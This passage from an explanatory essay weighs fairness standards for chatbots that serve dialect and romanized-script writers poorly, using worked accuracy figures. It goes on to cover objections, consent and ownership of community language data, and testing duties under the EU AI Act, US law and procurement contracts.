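| Train on dialect messages | 90 | 78 | 62 | 836 |
| Switch to a more even model | 70 | 66 | 60 | 678 |

A standard of equal scores favours the more even model, because it cuts the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 40 points to 10. It does so mainly by giving worse answers to 900 people. Dialect writers get 10 more correct answers, and everyone else gets 156 fewer. Taken strictly, the standard would rank a chatbot that was right half the time for everyone above all four choices, although nobody would be better off than now. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. The case for equality is stronger when people compete, for example when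 a chatbot helps them apply for the same jobs, because better help for one applicant then puts others at a disadvantage.

With a minimum of 80%, the converter is the best choice because it raises 300 romanized writers above the minimum. Dialect writers stay at 50%, and the owner could keep neglecting them for as long as money does more good elsewhere. Under a stricter reading of "a minimum for all", every row of the table fails, and the owner must send dialect messages to a person until the system is good enough. The result also depends on where the minimum is set. At 60%, the converter fails because it leaves dialect writers at 50%, while dialect training and the more even model both pass.

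Giving priority to the worst-served group favours dialect training, which raises the lowest score to 62%. Dialect training produces 12 more correct answers and the converter produces 18, so the owner gives up six correct answers to help that group. A milder version gives extra weight to improvements for the worst-served group but still counts improvements for everyone else. Under this version, dialect training is the better choice if a correct answer for a dialect writer counts for more than one and a half times as much as one for someone who writes in romanized text. If there were only 10 dialect writers, it would have to count for more than 15 times as much.

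For a health service, there is a good case for putting a minimum standard first, because a person with an urgent symptom needs a reliable answer whatever other people get. Once the service meets that standard, the owner still has reason to keep improving it for the group furthest behind. Score gaps work better as a warning sign than as a target, since a large gap shows where to look but can shrink because service to other groups gets worse.

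### Objections and replies

Many dialect speakers could avoid the problem by writing in the standard variety. Most German dialect speakers also know Standard German, and some in the 2023 survey said they found the standard easier to type. In the survey by Keleg and colleagues, six Egyptians and two Algerians said nobody should use Arabizi.

But not everyone can switch, since some people who speak Arabic at home cannot read its script. Switching can also take work. One respondent who lives abroad without an Arabic keyboard types through conversion tools, including ChatGPT, which "sometimes gets it right". People also need to know that they should switch, and a confident wrong answer, unlike a fallback reply, gives them no hint. A chatbot owner that relies on users to switch should at least tell them which varieties and scripts it has tested.

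Another objection is that many people do not want a chatbot that talks like them. The evidence supports this, particularly for African American English, but most of the service gap arises when the chatbot reads a message, not when it replies. In the German survey, more people wanted chatbots to understand dialect than to answer in it, and developers can provide the first without the second. Still, 34% would welcome answers in dialect, which is an argument for letting users choose.

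Small communities cost more to serve per person because collecting and labelling 10,000 dialect messages costs about the same for 50,000 speakers as for five million. A company with a limited budget can reasonably start with the larger group, and the priority standard does not require unlimited spending on the smallest.

Cost is a weaker objection to testing than to repair. Harvey and colleagues needed only a phone and typed questions to find what caused many of Rufus's failures. Some repairs may also be cheap. For example, extra training on web text with random letter changes needs no dialect data. A developer can be justified in delaying an expensive repair, but it should still tell users about the gap.

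### Who owns the data

The last objection is that closing the gap can itself do harm, because it usually takes more text from the people it is meant to help. Ziems and colleagues note that many people whose writing is used to train LLMs never consented and do not know about it, and that most users have little influence over how the systems are built. A company could use a community's messages to build and sell a better chatbot without giving the community anything in return.

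It matters whether people chose to contribute their writing. Jawad and colleagues took most of their Bangla dialect sentences from YouTube comments and Facebook groups, where people were writing to each other. The Swiss who sent researchers copies of their text messages in 2009 chose to take part. Asking first generally brings in less text and may over-represent enthusiasts. Asking matters most in small communities, where a reader may recognize a writer from spelling particular to one village.

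Copyright can protect a particular text, but nobody owns a dialect, so a community that wants a say in how its language data is used needs a contract or licence. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that has collected recordings for speech recognition, has its own licence, which requires data users to pass benefits back to Māori. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* goes beyond payment and calls for communities to help decide what counts as an error and under what conditions a system goes into use. Communities could then also refuse, but those that do may have worse service for longer. Speakers of one dialect will not all agree on this trade-off, and an organization that claims to represent them may not do so.

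### Duties to test

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to requiring tests by language variety, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Makers of these systems must use test data that are representative enough for the intended purpose and that take account of the place and setting of use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for specific groups. The high-risk list includes systems that sort emergency calls or emergency patients. It normally excludes ordinary shopping and customer-service chatbots, whose makers' main duty under the act is to make clear that users are dealing with a machine.

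These provisions do not name dialect or script. A regulator could reasonably read "representative" to include them, since testing an emergency system only in native script would not represent users who mostly type in Latin letters. Until regulators or courts settle the point, a maker could argue that a test in each official language is enough.

Laws against discrimination offer these users limited help. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, but it binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law, not most companies directly. In the United States, a dialect speaker would usually have to connect the bad service to a protected characteristic such as race or national origin.

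New York City requires yearly bias audits that compare the results of automated hiring tools by sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that misread African American English might produce a racial gap in such an audit, but the figures would not show that dialect was the cause. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that organizations evaluate fairness and bias.

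Even where the law does not require it, a hospital or city buying a chatbot can require separate scores for each variety and script its users write in, along with the number of messages behind each score, before it signs the contract. People who use a shopping assistant have no such contract to negotiate, so they depend on its owner or an outside auditor to run the test.
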